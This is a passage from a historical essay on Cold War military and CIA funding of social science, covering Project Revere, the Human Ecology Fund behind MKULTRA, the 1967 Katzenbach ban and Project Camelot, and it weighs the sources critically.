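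The patriotic appeal brought in the most returns and involved the most people. Half of those who passed a handbill on did so within ten minutes of getting it. The dollar payment had the highest rate of compliance and the most properly completed forms, but paying people was expensive and awkward. The researchers called the patriotic theme the most effective, which is fair if the aim is to spread a message widely at low cost. A sponsor who needed accurate forms might have preferred the dollar payment. Each appeal was tested in only one community, so the ranking could also reflect differences between the communities.

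A related test in Monroe, Washington, used 28 different leaflets asking people to donate blood. Appeals to give blood for servicemen worked better than appeals to bank it for one's own future use. The ongoing Korean War probably contributed to this result, and nobody repeated the comparison in a country whose people felt differently about their armed forces.

### What the townspeople knew

The team did not warn residents before a drop, though local officials usually knew. It asked newspapers and broadcasters to say nothing until it had finished, and the press sometimes described the drops afterward. De Fleur and Otto Larsen, another team member, counted about 750,000 leaflets dropped on 35 unwarned communities, according to the local history *When 35,000 leaflets fell on McCleary*.

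Townspeople learned different things about the project's purpose. In Issaquah they thought they were helping to advertise coffee. In other places the leaflets carried the signature of the state's civil defense director, and the interviewers who came to ask about them said they were civil defense representatives. In the eight towns, the leaflet said it was part of a "scientific test" of ways to give official instructions after an attack, and the reply card was addressed to Project Revere at the university. At least one version called leaflets defense weapons and the project "weapons research".

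All of that was partly true, since the state's civil defense office did want the results. But the texts that Friedman reproduces do not mention that the Air Force was paying, or that it wanted to learn how to write propaganda for foreign populations. One leaflet told readers that nobody could force them to mail the card, but they had no chance to decline being studied. The same was true of Reddit users more than seventy years later.

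### Dodd's two masters

Dodd raised the problem in the title of a paper, "Can the Social Scientist Serve Two Masters?" In the passage Friedman quotes, the Air Force's interests look much like a scientist's. The Air Force wanted to know how far, how fast, how fully and how effectively a message would spread, and it wanted answers as general as possible. De Fleur likewise wrote that the sponsor let the team define the problem and design the studies, and asked only that they concern leaflets.

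Simpson thinks that condition mattered a great deal, because leaflets had almost no civilian use. De Fleur answered that every medium depends on perception, learning and conversation, so leaflets could stand in for the others. His argument is reasonable for the finding that word of mouth distorts messages, which laboratory studies of rumor had also shown. It is weaker for the research on the best number of leaflets to drop, a question few people outside the military needed to answer.

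The interests of the Air Force and of scholarship conflicted most clearly over disclosure. Simpson reports that the Air Force treated its sponsorship as classified and that Dodd left it out of an early article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, a leading journal, so scholars who read the article could not take the sponsor's interest into account. The secrecy was incomplete. *Newsweek* reported within weeks that an Air Force plane had dropped the Salt Lake City cards, and Dodd and De Fleur later wrote openly about the funding. The team members seem to have had few qualms. The leaders of the individual studies had served in World War II and saw the work as a way to help their country while studying communication.

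Friedman also writes that, after the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, a reporter discovered that an Air Force liaison officer on Project Revere belonged to the CIA. He says Revere was part of MKULTRA, the agency's secret research on controlling behavior, but he doesn't name the reporter or cite a document. The CIA didn't approve MKULTRA until April 1953, when Revere was in its last year. Simpson, who looked hard for hidden CIA money in communication research and found some elsewhere, names only the Air Force as Revere's funder.

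The part about the officer may still be true. The CIA was interested in leaflets, and sent them into Eastern Europe by balloon until a Czech airliner crashed in 1956 after its controls became entangled with the balloons. But the CIA's interest in the results is not evidence that it paid for them, and for now the MKULTRA claim is unproven. The records of the Air Force's Psychological Warfare Research Division under Major James Monroe, which helped issue the project's nontechnical report, would be the place to check.

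### Did security agencies create communication research?

Simpson argues that military, intelligence and propaganda agencies spent tens of millions of dollars on social scientists in the first decades of the Cold War, and that this money shaped communication research as it became a university discipline between about 1950 and 1955. As a result, he thinks, scholars came to study communication mainly as a way for elites to manage everyone else, which he calls a "paradigm of domination".

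Project Revere supports part of the argument. It led to 17 technical reports and 54 journal papers, and at least six of its researchers based doctoral dissertations on its data. Simpson also cites larger cases. In one, the CIA gave the opinion researcher Hadley Cantril and a colleague $1 million in 1956 to study attitudes abroad, and Cantril said in print that the money came from the Rockefeller Foundation. Simpson also describes the CIA as the main funder of MIT's Center for International Studies, whose scholars wrote much of what academic journals published on psychological warfare in the late 1950s.

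Simpson is less reliable on some details. He puts the number of Revere leaflets in the millions, several times De Fleur and Larsen's count. He also links the project's warnings to the "bomber gap", the exaggerated fear that the Soviet Union had more long-range bombers, but that scare took hold in the mid-1950s, after the drops had ended. These problems don't undermine his evidence about who funded the research, but they do suggest some caution where he infers scholars' views from their funders' interests.

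*The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) offers a different account, though it does not reply to Simpson directly. It follows Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist who ran a research bureau at Columbia University. His central idea was that the mass media rarely change minds on their own but can do so when people also campaign face to face. He developed it in the late 1930s for the Rockefeller Foundation, which wanted to promote educational radio. He then applied it to wartime propaganda, to reducing prejudice after the war, and to psychological warfare once the Cold War began.

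Pooley accepts that patrons chose the topics and even the kinds of question, especially questions about short-term persuasion. But Lazarsfeld also used the patrons to pay for the studies of method and decision-making that interested him most. This resembles the mutual adjustment between the Navy and psychologists.

Simpson and Pooley disagree about where the idea of personal influence came from. Simpson attributes most of its development between the late 1940s and 1955 to propaganda and covert warfare studies in the Philippines and the Middle East. Pooley finds its core in Lazarsfeld's work on educational radio, and a fuller version in a private Rockefeller report of 1940. These earlier dates are strong evidence that Cold War agencies did not originate the idea, although they may have paid to refine it.

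The 1940 report and the later Rockefeller grant to Yale are weak evidence that the field began independently of propaganda. The report came from a group that the Rockefeller Foundation had assembled to plan how to counter German propaganda and build American support for entering the war, if it came to that. The Roosevelt administration considered such a step too sensitive, so the foundation was doing some of the government's work. The later grant does not by itself show that Hovland's research had moved away from military concerns.

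Before 1939, a loosely organized field of "propaganda studies" had partly aimed to teach Americans to recognize and resist propaganda. Communication research replaced that aim with making propaganda more effective. Some interest in resistance survived at Yale, where researchers found that people who had heard both sides of an argument were more resistant to opposing arguments later.

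## The CIA's Human Ecology Fund

The Navy usually let psychologists know who was funding them, but the CIA often did not. According to the historian Alfred McCoy, the CIA spent about $25 million from 1953 to 1963 on MKULTRA, its secret behavior-control program. The program is best known for its LSD experiments, but it also funded research in psychology, sociology and anthropology. Some of the money reached universities through a CIA front, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which became the Human Ecology Fund in 1961.

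Two people from Project Revere appear in the fund's records. James Monroe, the fund's executive director from 1961 to 1963, was apparently the Air Force major of that name. The fund's 1961 annual report also lists Melvin De Fleur as a grant holder, though there is no sign that he knew the money came from the CIA. Both connections came years after Revere's leaflet drops, so they are not evidence that the CIA paid for the project.

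### How the front worked

The arrangement grew out of a request that Richard Helms, then acting head of the CIA's covert operations, made in April 1953. He asked the agency's director, Allen Dulles, to let its Technical Services Staff spend 6 percent of its research budget without signed contracts. According to the project description attached to the request, scientists in these fields did not want to sign agreements with the CIA because doing so could ruin their reputations, and many other scientists "are not and should not be aware of our interest". The share later rose to 20 percent. Helms's request survives as an attachment to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA*, which the agency's inspector general, John Earman, produced in 1963 in a single copy.

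The money for a Human Ecology grant then moved in steps.

1. Technical Services officials certified that a payment fell within MKULTRA, and the CIA's finance office paid it without a contract or the usual full audit.
2. The money went to the Society. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKULTRA, explained in a 1983 deposition that the Society was a "funding mechanism" that kept the CIA's part in a project from being apparent, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a private research library in Washington.
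3. The Society presented itself as an ordinary foundation. Its founder was Harold Wolff, a Cornell neurologist known for research on stress and migraine, and the diplomat Adolf Berle sat on its board.
4. The Society looked for researchers. In December 1956 Wolff asked the anthropologist Margaret Mead for her institute's mailing list, so that he could tell its members about possible research money. Mead told him how to get preaddressed envelopes. No known document shows that she understood his real interest.
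5. Researchers did the work, accounted for the money and published as they would with any grant.
6. CIA staff had access to the reports, and they now had a reason to telephone the researcher with questions.

John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist involved with the Society, told senators that it ran "exactly like any other foundation" and that there were "no strings attached to anybody" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*, 1977). He guessed that the Society had about $150,000 a year but asked the senators not to hold him to the figure, which looks low for the later years. The 55 entries in the fund's report on its grants in the early 1960s total roughly $860,000, which is more than $200,000 a year even if the grants covered four years. That would still be less than a tenth of MKULTRA's average annual spending.

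### Who knew

According to Earman's report, the CIA funded specialists in universities, hospitals and research organizations through grants from apparent foundations. The specialist's institution did not learn of the CIA's interest, and the specialist could publish everything except the intelligence implications. The system, he wrote, "in effect 'buys a piece' of the specialist", who then helped the CIA pursue those implications.

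Earman was writing about people who knew of the CIA's role, although the phrase sounds like a description of scholars the agency had fooled. Key individuals had to qualify for a top secret clearance, and the CIA told them it was the sponsor. It usually did not tell them about parallel projects in their own field, and it told their universities nothing.

Most people who took Human Ecology money had agreed only to accept a foundation's grant, whereas a specialist with a clearance had agreed to work for the CIA and to hide it from an employer. Gittinger testified that many innocent people received the money and that the CIA never asked them to do anything. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director in 1977, counted 185 outside researchers and assistants and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, in the surviving MKULTRA files. He told senators that most of them had not known about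 the CIA's sponsorship.

Sometimes the deception was more direct. John Marks, a former State Department official who obtained many of the MKULTRA records, found that Cornell had hired an anthropologist before learning that the CIA's security office would not clear her. Wolff lied to her about where the money came from.

The CIA could also use a real government sponsor as cover. In 1955 the Office of Naval Research appeared to be funding a study of ways to cause concussion and amnesia without warning or clear marks on the body. A CIA official later agreed before the Senate that the Navy had been a conduit for CIA money. According to CIA records that Senator Richard Schweiker described, the experimenter learned of the CIA's role, and the agency then moved the project into MKULTRA but never funded the next stage. Confirming that the Navy's grant was real would not have revealed that the money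 came from the CIA.

### Grants for content and grants for respectability

Some Human Ecology grants paid for information the CIA wanted. Several grants supported studies of Hungarians who fled after the 1956 uprising, which Gittinger considered a useful source on the personalities of Communists. The anthropologist William Carr received $48,480 to identify what shapes Chinese behavior, and in 1964 he joined the fund's staff. The psychologist Charles Osgood received $83,406, the largest sum the fund's report lists for a named scholar, to study whether people in different cultures organize meanings in similar ways. That is a basic question about language, and the answer would also help anyone writing propaganda for foreign audiences.

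Raymond Prince, a psychiatrist, received a $4,060 grant to study how Yoruba healers in Nigeria treated mental illness. According to a declassified CIA paper, the study was valuable for its information on little-known drugs, and Prince could also help to identify promising young people of interest to the agency. A censor has deleted the word that specified what kind of people. Prince knew nothing of the agency's interest when he took the money.

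The most harmful grants went to Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at McGill University's Allan Memorial Institute in Montreal. Over weeks or months, Cameron tried to break down patients' existing patterns of behavior with drug-induced sleep and electroshock, then to implant new ones by playing recorded messages to the patients over and over. They had come for ordinary psychiatric treatment. One of them, Velma Orlikow, later sued the CIA.

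Other grants mainly made the Society look respectable. A CIA source told Marks that the money for the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers and the sociologist Erving Goffman supported their own unrelated work and "bought legitimacy" for the Society. It also made the recipients grateful, and an agency employee could then call Skinner to ask for his ideas. Smaller awards, such as $948.75 for a study of skulls and $4,525 for a second look at the suburb of Levittown, New York, probably had the same purpose, though the only evidence is that their subjects have no obvious use in intelligence work.

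Other grants could fit either description. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif received $8,500 for research on small groups, a subject the Navy was funding openly. The CIA may have had practical reasons to fund this research, but Sherif's name would also have looked good in an annual report.

Price (2016) stresses in *Cold War Anthropology* that scholars often pursued their own questions while sponsors had other uses for the answers, whether the money was hidden or, like the Navy's grants, open. Gottlieb testified that the Society usually found someone already working in an area that interested the CIA and encouraged that person to continue. But because the CIA hid its role, scholars could not decide whether to accept its money, and their readers could not take the sponsor's interests into account.

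Much of the secrecy was unnecessary by the CIA's own standards. Earman's inspectors concluded that many of the projects in psychology, sociology, anthropology and handwriting analysis were not sensitive enough to justify bypassing normal controls. The program's managers had already moved away from these fields in 1962.

### No method of mind control

MKULTRA did not find a way to control minds. By 1960 the CIA knew of no truth serum, knockout pill, aphrodisiac or "recruitment pill" that worked, and Earman found the situation largely unchanged three years later. In eight years the agency had used disabling drugs in only nine operations, two-thirds of them interrogations. Some officers refused, on moral grounds, to use the drugs. Much of this came from a 1960 study by Gottlieb, who had reason to report successes to his superiors, so the failures he reported are strong evidence.

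Gittinger reached a similar conclusion about "brainwashing", the supposed Communist technique that had helped start the research. By 1962 or 1963, he testified, CIA researchers had come to see it as largely a matter of isolating a person and prolonging the stress of interrogation. He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a film about a brainwashed assassin, "made something impossible look plausible". Turner agreed with a senator that the experiments had produced few useful results. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, so nobody can check every project, but no evidence of a hidden success has emerged.

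The research did affect interrogation. In July 1963 Earman reported progress toward a "total psychological theory of interrogation" in which drugs had only a supporting role. The same month the agency completed a manual, *KUBARK Counterintelligence Interrogation* (KUBARK was the CIA's code name for itself).

Some of the research behind the manual can be traced. In the 1950s Wolff and his Cornell colleague Lawrence Hinkle studied Communist interrogation for Dulles and found that it relied on isolation, fatigue and constant pressure rather than secret drugs. Hinkle then wrote about how such stress affects the brain for *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (1961), a scholarly book. Herbert Zimmer, one of its editors, and Martin Orne, who wrote its chapter on hypnosis, both had Human Ecology grants. The manual cited Hinkle and Orne, and it advised interrogators to weaken prisoners' resistance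 by cutting them off from ordinary sights, sounds and company.

This is good evidence that research on stress and isolation influenced the manual, but it doesn't show that every related grant did. The fund also paid for a review of research on sleep and a study of how people react to isolation. Those subjects match parts of the manual, but that material could have come from other published work. The manual became the basis for interrogations in Vietnam and later under anti-communist dictatorships in Latin America, according to the National Security Archive. Research on stress also had a protective use, since projects at Cornell looked for ways to train agents to resist Chinese interrogators.

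### One grant in seven

In the mid-1970s a U.S. Senate committee led by Frank Church, usually called the Church Committee, measured how often the CIA used foundations as cover. Of 700 grants over $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966, at least 108, about 15 percent, involved CIA money. So did nearly half of the grants for international activities and more than a third of those in the physical, life and social sciences. The count excluded the three largest foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie.

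Many of these were real foundations that passed on CIA money alongside their own. A 1966 CIA study argued that real foundations made the best cover, because members of a funded group could assure themselves and hostile critics that its income was private.

The count leaves out the three foundations, which gave a great deal of money, so 15 percent is not an estimate for all foundation grants. It also leaves out small grants, and 38 of the 55 entries in the Human Ecology Fund's report were for less than $10,000. Still, a social scientist who took a larger grant from a lesser-known foundation in 1965 had a substantial chance of taking CIA money.

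### The 1967 exposure and the Katzenbach ban

In April 1961, a Kennedy administration memorandum warned of a "real hazard" that CIA-backed groups would lose their value as outsiders saw through their cover, according to a declassified history at the National Archives.

The exposure began in 1967 with the National Student Association, the main American student federation. The CIA had paid for its international work since 1952. Only the association's president and its vice president for international affairs were supposed to know, and each year the CIA briefed the new officers and had them sign a secrecy agreement. One student leader told *Ramparts* magazine about the funding, and reports about other organizations followed.

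President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee of three under Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state. One member was Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director, who had proposed exempting MKULTRA from contracts fourteen years earlier. On March 29, 1967, Johnson approved the committee's recommendation that no federal agency covertly fund the country's educational or private voluntary organizations, directly or indirectly. Existing support had to end by December 31, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to the President of the Committee on Overseas Voluntary Activities*. A note to Katzenbach in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson* records that Helms agreed most of the payments should stop but worried about publicly announcing a categorical ban.

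The ban was the main rule to come out of the foundation scandal, but the Human Ecology Fund had already shut down around 1965. Gittinger said the CIA had begun to wind it down because staff realized it could compromise universities.

### The Senate inquiries

In 1973 Helms and Gottlieb had most of the MKULTRA files destroyed. Two years later, a presidential commission and the Church Committee made the program public. The best-known case was the death of Frank Olson, a civilian Army scientist who fell from a New York hotel window in 1953, days after CIA staff secretly gave him LSD. Some of his family have questioned the official finding of suicide. Investigators also learned that federal narcotics agents had secretly drugged people in CIA apartments in New York and San Francisco. In 1963 Earman had recommended ending such tests on Americans, largely because discovery could damage the CIA,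 and the agency suspended them.

In 1977 a CIA employee answering freedom of information requests found seven more boxes of financial records. They had escaped destruction because the budget office had filed them among its own papers. They contained the names of researchers and institutions, and Turner described the records to a joint Senate hearing that August.

Senator Edward Kennedy wanted the CIA to notify every university it had used. Turner feared that this could damage universities that had not known of the CIA's involvement, and agreed only to look for a way to tell them privately. Kennedy thought the universities needed the facts to protect themselves. His argument was stronger, because newspapers were already printing names and an innocent university could not convincingly deny a rumor that the CIA refused to confirm or correct.

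### Rules for experiments on people

Presidents, rather than Congress, wrote the lasting rules on human research by intelligence agencies. In February 1976, Gerald Ford's Executive Order 11905 barred the agencies from drug experiments on people without written and witnessed consent. Jimmy Carter extended the restriction in 1978 to all research on human subjects, and Ronald Reagan kept it in 1981 as section 2.10 of Executive Order 12333, which is still in force. Section 2.10 lets an intelligence agency sponsor, contract for or conduct research on people only if the agency follows Department of Health and Human Services guidelines, which include the Common Rule, and documents the subjects' informed consent. In 1976 the Senate unanimously passed Kennedy's bill to put CIA research under a national commission, but the rules that lasted are in an executive order, which a later president could change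 without a vote in Congress.

The Katzenbach ban covered only secret payments to organizations. The U.S. Senate committee did not object to open contracts between universities and intelligence agencies, which it thought did not endanger anyone's integrity. The ban also did not cover individual scholars. According to Ifestos' *American academic community and CIA*, the CIA was still secretly using academics at more than 100 American colleges, universities and related institutes in the mid-1970s. At most of these institutions, only the academics involved knew. Some made introductions for the agency, and others wrote material for it.

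The ban also did not cover private companies. Gittinger told the senators about Psychological Assessments, a business that received CIA money but was not part of MKULTRA. Section 2.7 of Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to contract with companies and institutions without revealing who is paying, though a contract with a university needs the consent of its officials. Secret research by a willing scholar can therefore be legal if the right administrators know about it, even if colleagues and students do not.

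Section 2.10 protects the people researchers study but offers little protection to the researchers themselves or their readers. A refugee must give informed consent before being interviewed for an agency's study, but the rule does not require a journal article to name its sponsor, a gap that matters again in AI persuasion research. The rule also does not stop an agency from using published studies that others funded.

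## Project Camelot

Unlike the CIA, which hid its part in the Human Ecology Fund, the Army openly sponsored Project Camelot, a plan to study how revolutions start and how governments might prevent them. It would have been the largest American social science project since World War II. After a consultant concealed the Army's role from scholars in Chile, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled the project in July 1965, before data collection began.

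### The Army's office at American University

The Army's psychological warfare staff founded the Special Operations Research Office (SORO) at American University in 1956. SORO first wrote handbooks for Americans serving abroad, then moved into research on insurgency. By the mid-1960s the Army was paying it about $2 million a year. The university had lost its accreditation twice by the early 1950s. With SORO, it ranked among the top ten universities in federal social research, according to Rohde's essay for the Stimson Center.

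In 1963 the psychologist Theodore Vallance, SORO's director, told a House subcommittee that the "U.S. ideological offensive" needed more and better research (Hunt, 2007, *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research*). The following year the Army gave SORO the contract for Camelot, worth $4 million to $6 million over three to four years. That is about $1.5 million a year, nearly as much as the Office of Naval Research had spent on all of psychology in an average year of its first decade.

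Vallance's office described the project in a letter to scholars dated December 4, 1964, which the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz reprinted in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot* (1967). Researchers would look for ways to measure a country's potential for "internal war", meaning revolution or insurgency. They would also identify what a government could do to reduce that potential, and judge whether a system to supply the information for both tasks was feasible. The project was unclassified, and the letter named the Army and the Defense Department as its sponsors. The letter also described the Army's duty to help friendly governments deal with insurgents.

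### Predicting a revolution

Project Camelot's full title was "Methods for Predicting and Influencing Social Change and Internal War Potential". *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) describes four stages of work, which SORO expected to produce at least forty reports by July 1968.

1. In the first year, researchers would build a model of society from existing studies. They relied on the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who separated the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep social divisions, from its precipitants, the events that set off the violence.
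2. They would test the model on 21 past conflicts, from the Argentine revolution of 1943 to the Turkish coup of 1960.
3. They would study five countries that seemed vulnerable. The list in February 1965 was Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela.
4. They would try out the revised model on a single country to see how well it predicted events.

A weakness of the second stage was that all 21 cases were places where conflict had broken out. If 18 of them had very unequal land ownership, that would reveal little about the causes of revolution unless the researchers also knew how many peaceful countries had similar inequality. The later field studies might have exposed the problem, but only after years of work. Nisbet (1966), in *Project Camelot*, thought the project might be the worst scientific project in centuries, "worst conceived, worst advised, worst designed, and worst executed",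 though possibly good for government policy in the long run.

Camelot's designers had high hopes for it. The director, Rex Hopper, had been a missionary in Latin America in the 1920s before becoming a sociologist of revolution, and he gave up his post at Brooklyn College to run the project. He feared a revolution in the United States, where he expected computers to put masses of people out of work and leave a small elite in power. Two other sociologists on the project, Jessie Bernard and Robert Boguslaw, wanted to find nonviolent ways to settle conflicts that armies usually settled by force. Vallance told Congress that the name stood for a stable society with "peace and justice for all".

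### The protest in Chile

Chile was never a planned site. Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was going there on other business and arranged with SORO to ask whether research there would be feasible. In Santiago in April 1965, he falsely told scholars that the National Science Foundation was paying for the project and that famous sociologists, including Robert Merton, were taking part. According to Galtung's *Después del proyecto Camelot*, the rector of the Catholic University in Santiago later complained that every reference to the Army had been carefully erased from the copy of the design Nutini handed out. Nobody has established why Nutini lied, but Rohde suggests he may have wanted to look important or to avoid attacks on the project.

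The deception was easy to expose because the sponsorship was not secret. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, had a written invitation from Hopper and a document naming the Army. He declined the invitation. In a letter quoted in *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966), he explained that his reason was the study's design, in which "we" studied "them" and which leaned toward US military intervention, and not the Army's money. He called the design an insult to Latin America. He also told Chilean colleagues what he knew, and on April 23 one of them, Edmundo Fuenzalida, confronted Nutini over lunch.

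The argument stayed inside the universities for more than a month. Around the start of June, scholars told the finance minister about Camelot, and Raúl Urzúa, who ran the Catholic University's sociology school, gave the full plan to the editor of the Communist daily *El Siglo*, which began publishing it in mid-June. Chileans had fresh reason to be suspicious because the United States had sent 24,000 troops to the Dominican Republic in April to stop rebels from restoring an elected president. Chile's president, Eduardo Frei, denounced Camelot as unwanted interference.

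Some accusations went too far. Jorge Montes, a Communist deputy, told Chile's Chamber of Deputies that Camelot was already spying in Chile and eight other countries, although no fieldwork had begun anywhere. Andrés Aylwin, who led the Chamber's investigation, made a better criticism, pointing out that the design treated hunger and unemployment as important only because they might lead to revolt.

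The US ambassador, Ralph Dungan, cabled Washington on June 14 to demand an explanation. The *Washington Star* broke the story in the United States on June 27, and McNamara canceled the project on July 8, hours before a congressional inquiry opened.

Rohde thinks rivalry between the State and Defense Departments explains the cancellation better than any scholarly objection. Defense had more than $20 million for social research in 1965, against $125,000 for the State Department's intelligence bureau, and the diplomats resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy. They had doubts about Camelot but no power to stop it until Chileans protested. One State Department official wrote that the uproar allowed action against a "danger we suspected but were unable to prove". This account fits the timing well, though the diplomats could not have stopped the project so quickly without the scandal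 in Chile.

Camelot also hurt researchers who had nothing to do with it. A year later, Diuguid reported from Santiago that more people, especially educated people, were refusing to answer surveys, and that the head of the University of Chile's journalism school had dropped a planned poll. In an August 1965 survey, only 16 percent of respondents had heard of Camelot. They were the best educated respondents, and all of them condemned it.

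### Rohde's two scales

Rohde uses Edwards's contrast between a single project and the institutions around it to explain why Camelot's staff found the outrage so hard to understand.

Up close, Camelot looked like open scholarship. Hopper had been studying Latin American revolutions since the 1930s, and nobody had told him what to conclude. The design drew on leading political scientists, and SORO intended to publish its country studies. Researchers could honestly believe they were building a theory and preventing bloodshed.

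At the large scale, the same work served a contested policy. The Army wanted to influence social change in other countries, as the project's title made plain, and the United States had long intervened in Latin America. The researchers' good faith would not affect how the Army used an accurate forecast of a revolution. Rohde therefore wants scholars to judge security funding at this scale, considering what the patron is doing elsewhere.

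SORO had planned to study French-speaking separatists in Quebec. In May 1965 the State Department asked the Army to drop the study because Canadians would resent any hint of American interference, and the Army agreed on June 8. US officials could evidently see the political meaning of such research when it concerned a close ally. Rohde notes that nobody raised the same concern for the Latin American countries on the list, and sees a racial double standard in the difference.

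The two-scale argument explains the outrage better than it helps a scholar decide which funding to refuse, because at the large scale almost any Pentagon-funded research on foreign societies serves a policy that somebody opposes. Galtung used a test that is easier to apply, which was whether a project's design took one side. He did not think that military sponsorship, secrecy or a political purpose was enough to settle whether a project was political. Camelot's staff would study how to help friendly governments against rebels, and Galtung could not imagine them keeping the contract if they had proposed to study how to help friendly rebels against a dictator.

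Galtung asks readers to imagine that in early 1956, months before the Hungarian uprising, the Soviet defense ministry had paid sociologists to study unrest in Hungary and advise the army on how to help the government there. Few Americans would have called that neutral research.

He also objected to what he called "scientific colonialism", in which the center for acquiring knowledge about a country lies outside it. Foreign scholars collect the data, take it home and publish it, much as a colonial power ships out raw materials and sells back finished goods. This can happen even when the subject is harmless and the sponsor is a university.

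### The case for Camelot

Camelot had many defenders. Alfred de Grazia, who edited *American Behavioral Scientist*, asked why the Army could send men to be killed but could not pay for research that might make the killing unnecessary. William Goode, a sociologist and former student of Hopper's, thought it the most significant research project of the past decade. Defenders mainly argued that revolutions kill people, that armies will intervene in them whether or not scholars help, and that a better-informed army might use less force.

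Defenders of the project also argued that people should judge the uses of research rather than the research itself. Bernard argued that a finding about how to cause a social condition also shows how to prevent it. If the results were public, both rebels and generals could read them.

Judging research only by its use works fairly well for something like the Navy's small-group studies, whose uses were distant and varied. It works less well for Camelot, because one of the project's stated aims was to identify what governments could do to prevent internal war. Rohde objects that this approach ignores why an agency pays for the research. Galtung argued that only the largest countries could afford a $6 million study, so public results would not give everyone equal power. He also doubted that professors would soften the Pentagon, since officials were much better at manipulating intellectuals than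 the reverse.

The claim that Camelot would have reduced violence remains untested. Advice on land reform or jobs might have replaced some military operations. Galtung feared the same advice would keep juntas in power by easing discontent just enough to prevent revolt, and nothing in the project's documents ruled that out.

### The State Department's review

The congressional inquiry lasted four days and did little harm to either department. Senator Eugene McCarthy wanted a separate investigation, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk prevented it by asking to meet him privately.

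On August 2, President Lyndon Johnson instructed Rusk to set up procedures to ensure the "propriety" of government-sponsored social research on foreign policy. Rusk's department created the Foreign Affairs Research Council, to which the armed forces, the CIA and other foreign affairs agencies had to submit studies that involved foreign travel, contact with foreign citizens or other sensitive activities. Grants to universities were exempt, so a professor with an open Navy grant could do fieldwork abroad without the council's approval.

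The council's staff came from the State Department, and few had any training in social science. They considered the political climate in the host country, how sensitive the topic was, whether the sponsor was suitable and whether the study should be secret, but they did not judge the study's scientific quality. One official said that clearance meant only that a project was "not likely to prove seriously embarrassing to the Government".

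In its first two years the council reviewed 284 studies and refused six, or about 2 percent. It had more influence through conditions, which it attached to 40 percent of projects in its first year. The conditions usually raised the level of secrecy or required closer coordination with US officials abroad.

The review therefore protected US diplomacy rather than the people under study. Making a survey in Peru secret lowered the risk of a scandal, but it also made the Peruvians who answered it less likely to learn who wanted the answers. The criteria Rohde lists do not include informed consent, which ethics boards later took up, though with gaps. Galtung thought a government should ask permission from both the host government and the people it wanted to study.

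### Camelot in smaller pieces

The day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new assignment, "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency". The staff were to divide the old project into small studies and stress the limited aim of each. Army officials advised them to avoid catchy names and write in plain English.

Camelot's openness had made its exposure possible, and the Pentagon responded with more secrecy. In August, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, ordered the armed forces to classify documents that implied US involvement in another country's internal affairs. Researchers could publish individual studies but not disclose how they connected to the larger purpose. Brown also suggested using subcontractors to gather data abroad.

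The Army barred SORO's staff from speaking publicly about their work, several senior researchers left, and the office changed its name in 1966. But the wider program continued, and Herman (1998), in *Project Camelot and the Career of Cold War Psychology*, reports that four years later the Defense Department admitted it had not ended any social science projects because of the affair.

Herman also sees Camelot's influence in the 1973 coup that overthrew Chile's president, Salvador Allende. The link is Clark Abt, a Camelot consultant whose company won a Pentagon contract in 1965 to design a computer simulation of internal war in Latin America. The contract is evidence that the same people kept working on the same subject, but not that the simulation helped plan a coup eight years later.

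### The professional associations

Mark Solovey has argued that Camelot's collapse set off an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars began to doubt that social science could be free of politics. Rohde finds little sign of this in 1965 and 1966. At a joint meeting of anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists in Washington that December, an audience member suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems. A SORO newsletter reported that the panel "demolished" the audience member. No American professional association publicly condemned the project.

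Many scholars were angrier with the State Department than with the Pentagon. The anthropologist George Murdock called the new review a "dagger" aimed at the independence of behavioral scientists. He sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee that pressed the State Department to respect that independence. The Defense Department had asked for the committee and gave it more than $40,000 in its first year.

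The American Anthropological Association went furthest. In November 1965 it set up a committee to look into research sponsorship. A year later most members endorsed a statement that urged anthropologists to stay out of secret intelligence work and be wary of Pentagon money, but also encouraged them to make more of their research available to the government. The association adopted a code in 1967, but only as guidance. Even Marshall Sahlins, one of Camelot's fiercest critics, opposed binding rules, preferring "letting each man learn to live with himself".

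Political scientists were slower, beginning serious discussion only in February 1967, after reports that two leading figures in the American Political Science Association had received money from CIA fronts. A year later the association's ethics committee decided it was too early for a code on relations with the government.

Both associations valued academic freedom and did not want to forbid members from taking particular grants. Their reluctance was reasonable, but it left each scholar to judge a sponsor alone, often with less information than the sponsor had. A code could not have stopped Nutini from lying, but a rule requiring researchers to name their funder would have made the lie a clear offense.

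### Proposals for civilian money

Some scholars thought the government should create new institutions to fund social science. In 1966 Senator Fred Harris of Oklahoma proposed a National Social Science Foundation, separate from the National Science Foundation, to give the field its own civilian source of funding. Congress did not create the new foundation, but in 1968 it explicitly added the social sciences to the existing one's mission.

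Rohde still favors civilian funding for research on international affairs, because it would support questions that security agencies seldom ask, including critical questions about American power. Rohde concedes that persuading Congress to pay for it has never been easy. Civilian funding also would not have resolved Galtung's complaint about scientific colonialism, since American scholars with civilian grants could still have taken their data home.

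In fiscal 1968 the Defense Department had $27 million for research on foreign areas and the State Department had $5 million. The Defense Department remained the main funder of this research until Congress cut the department's social research budget at the end of the decade.

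## Simulmatics, the Cambridge Project and the Mansfield Amendment

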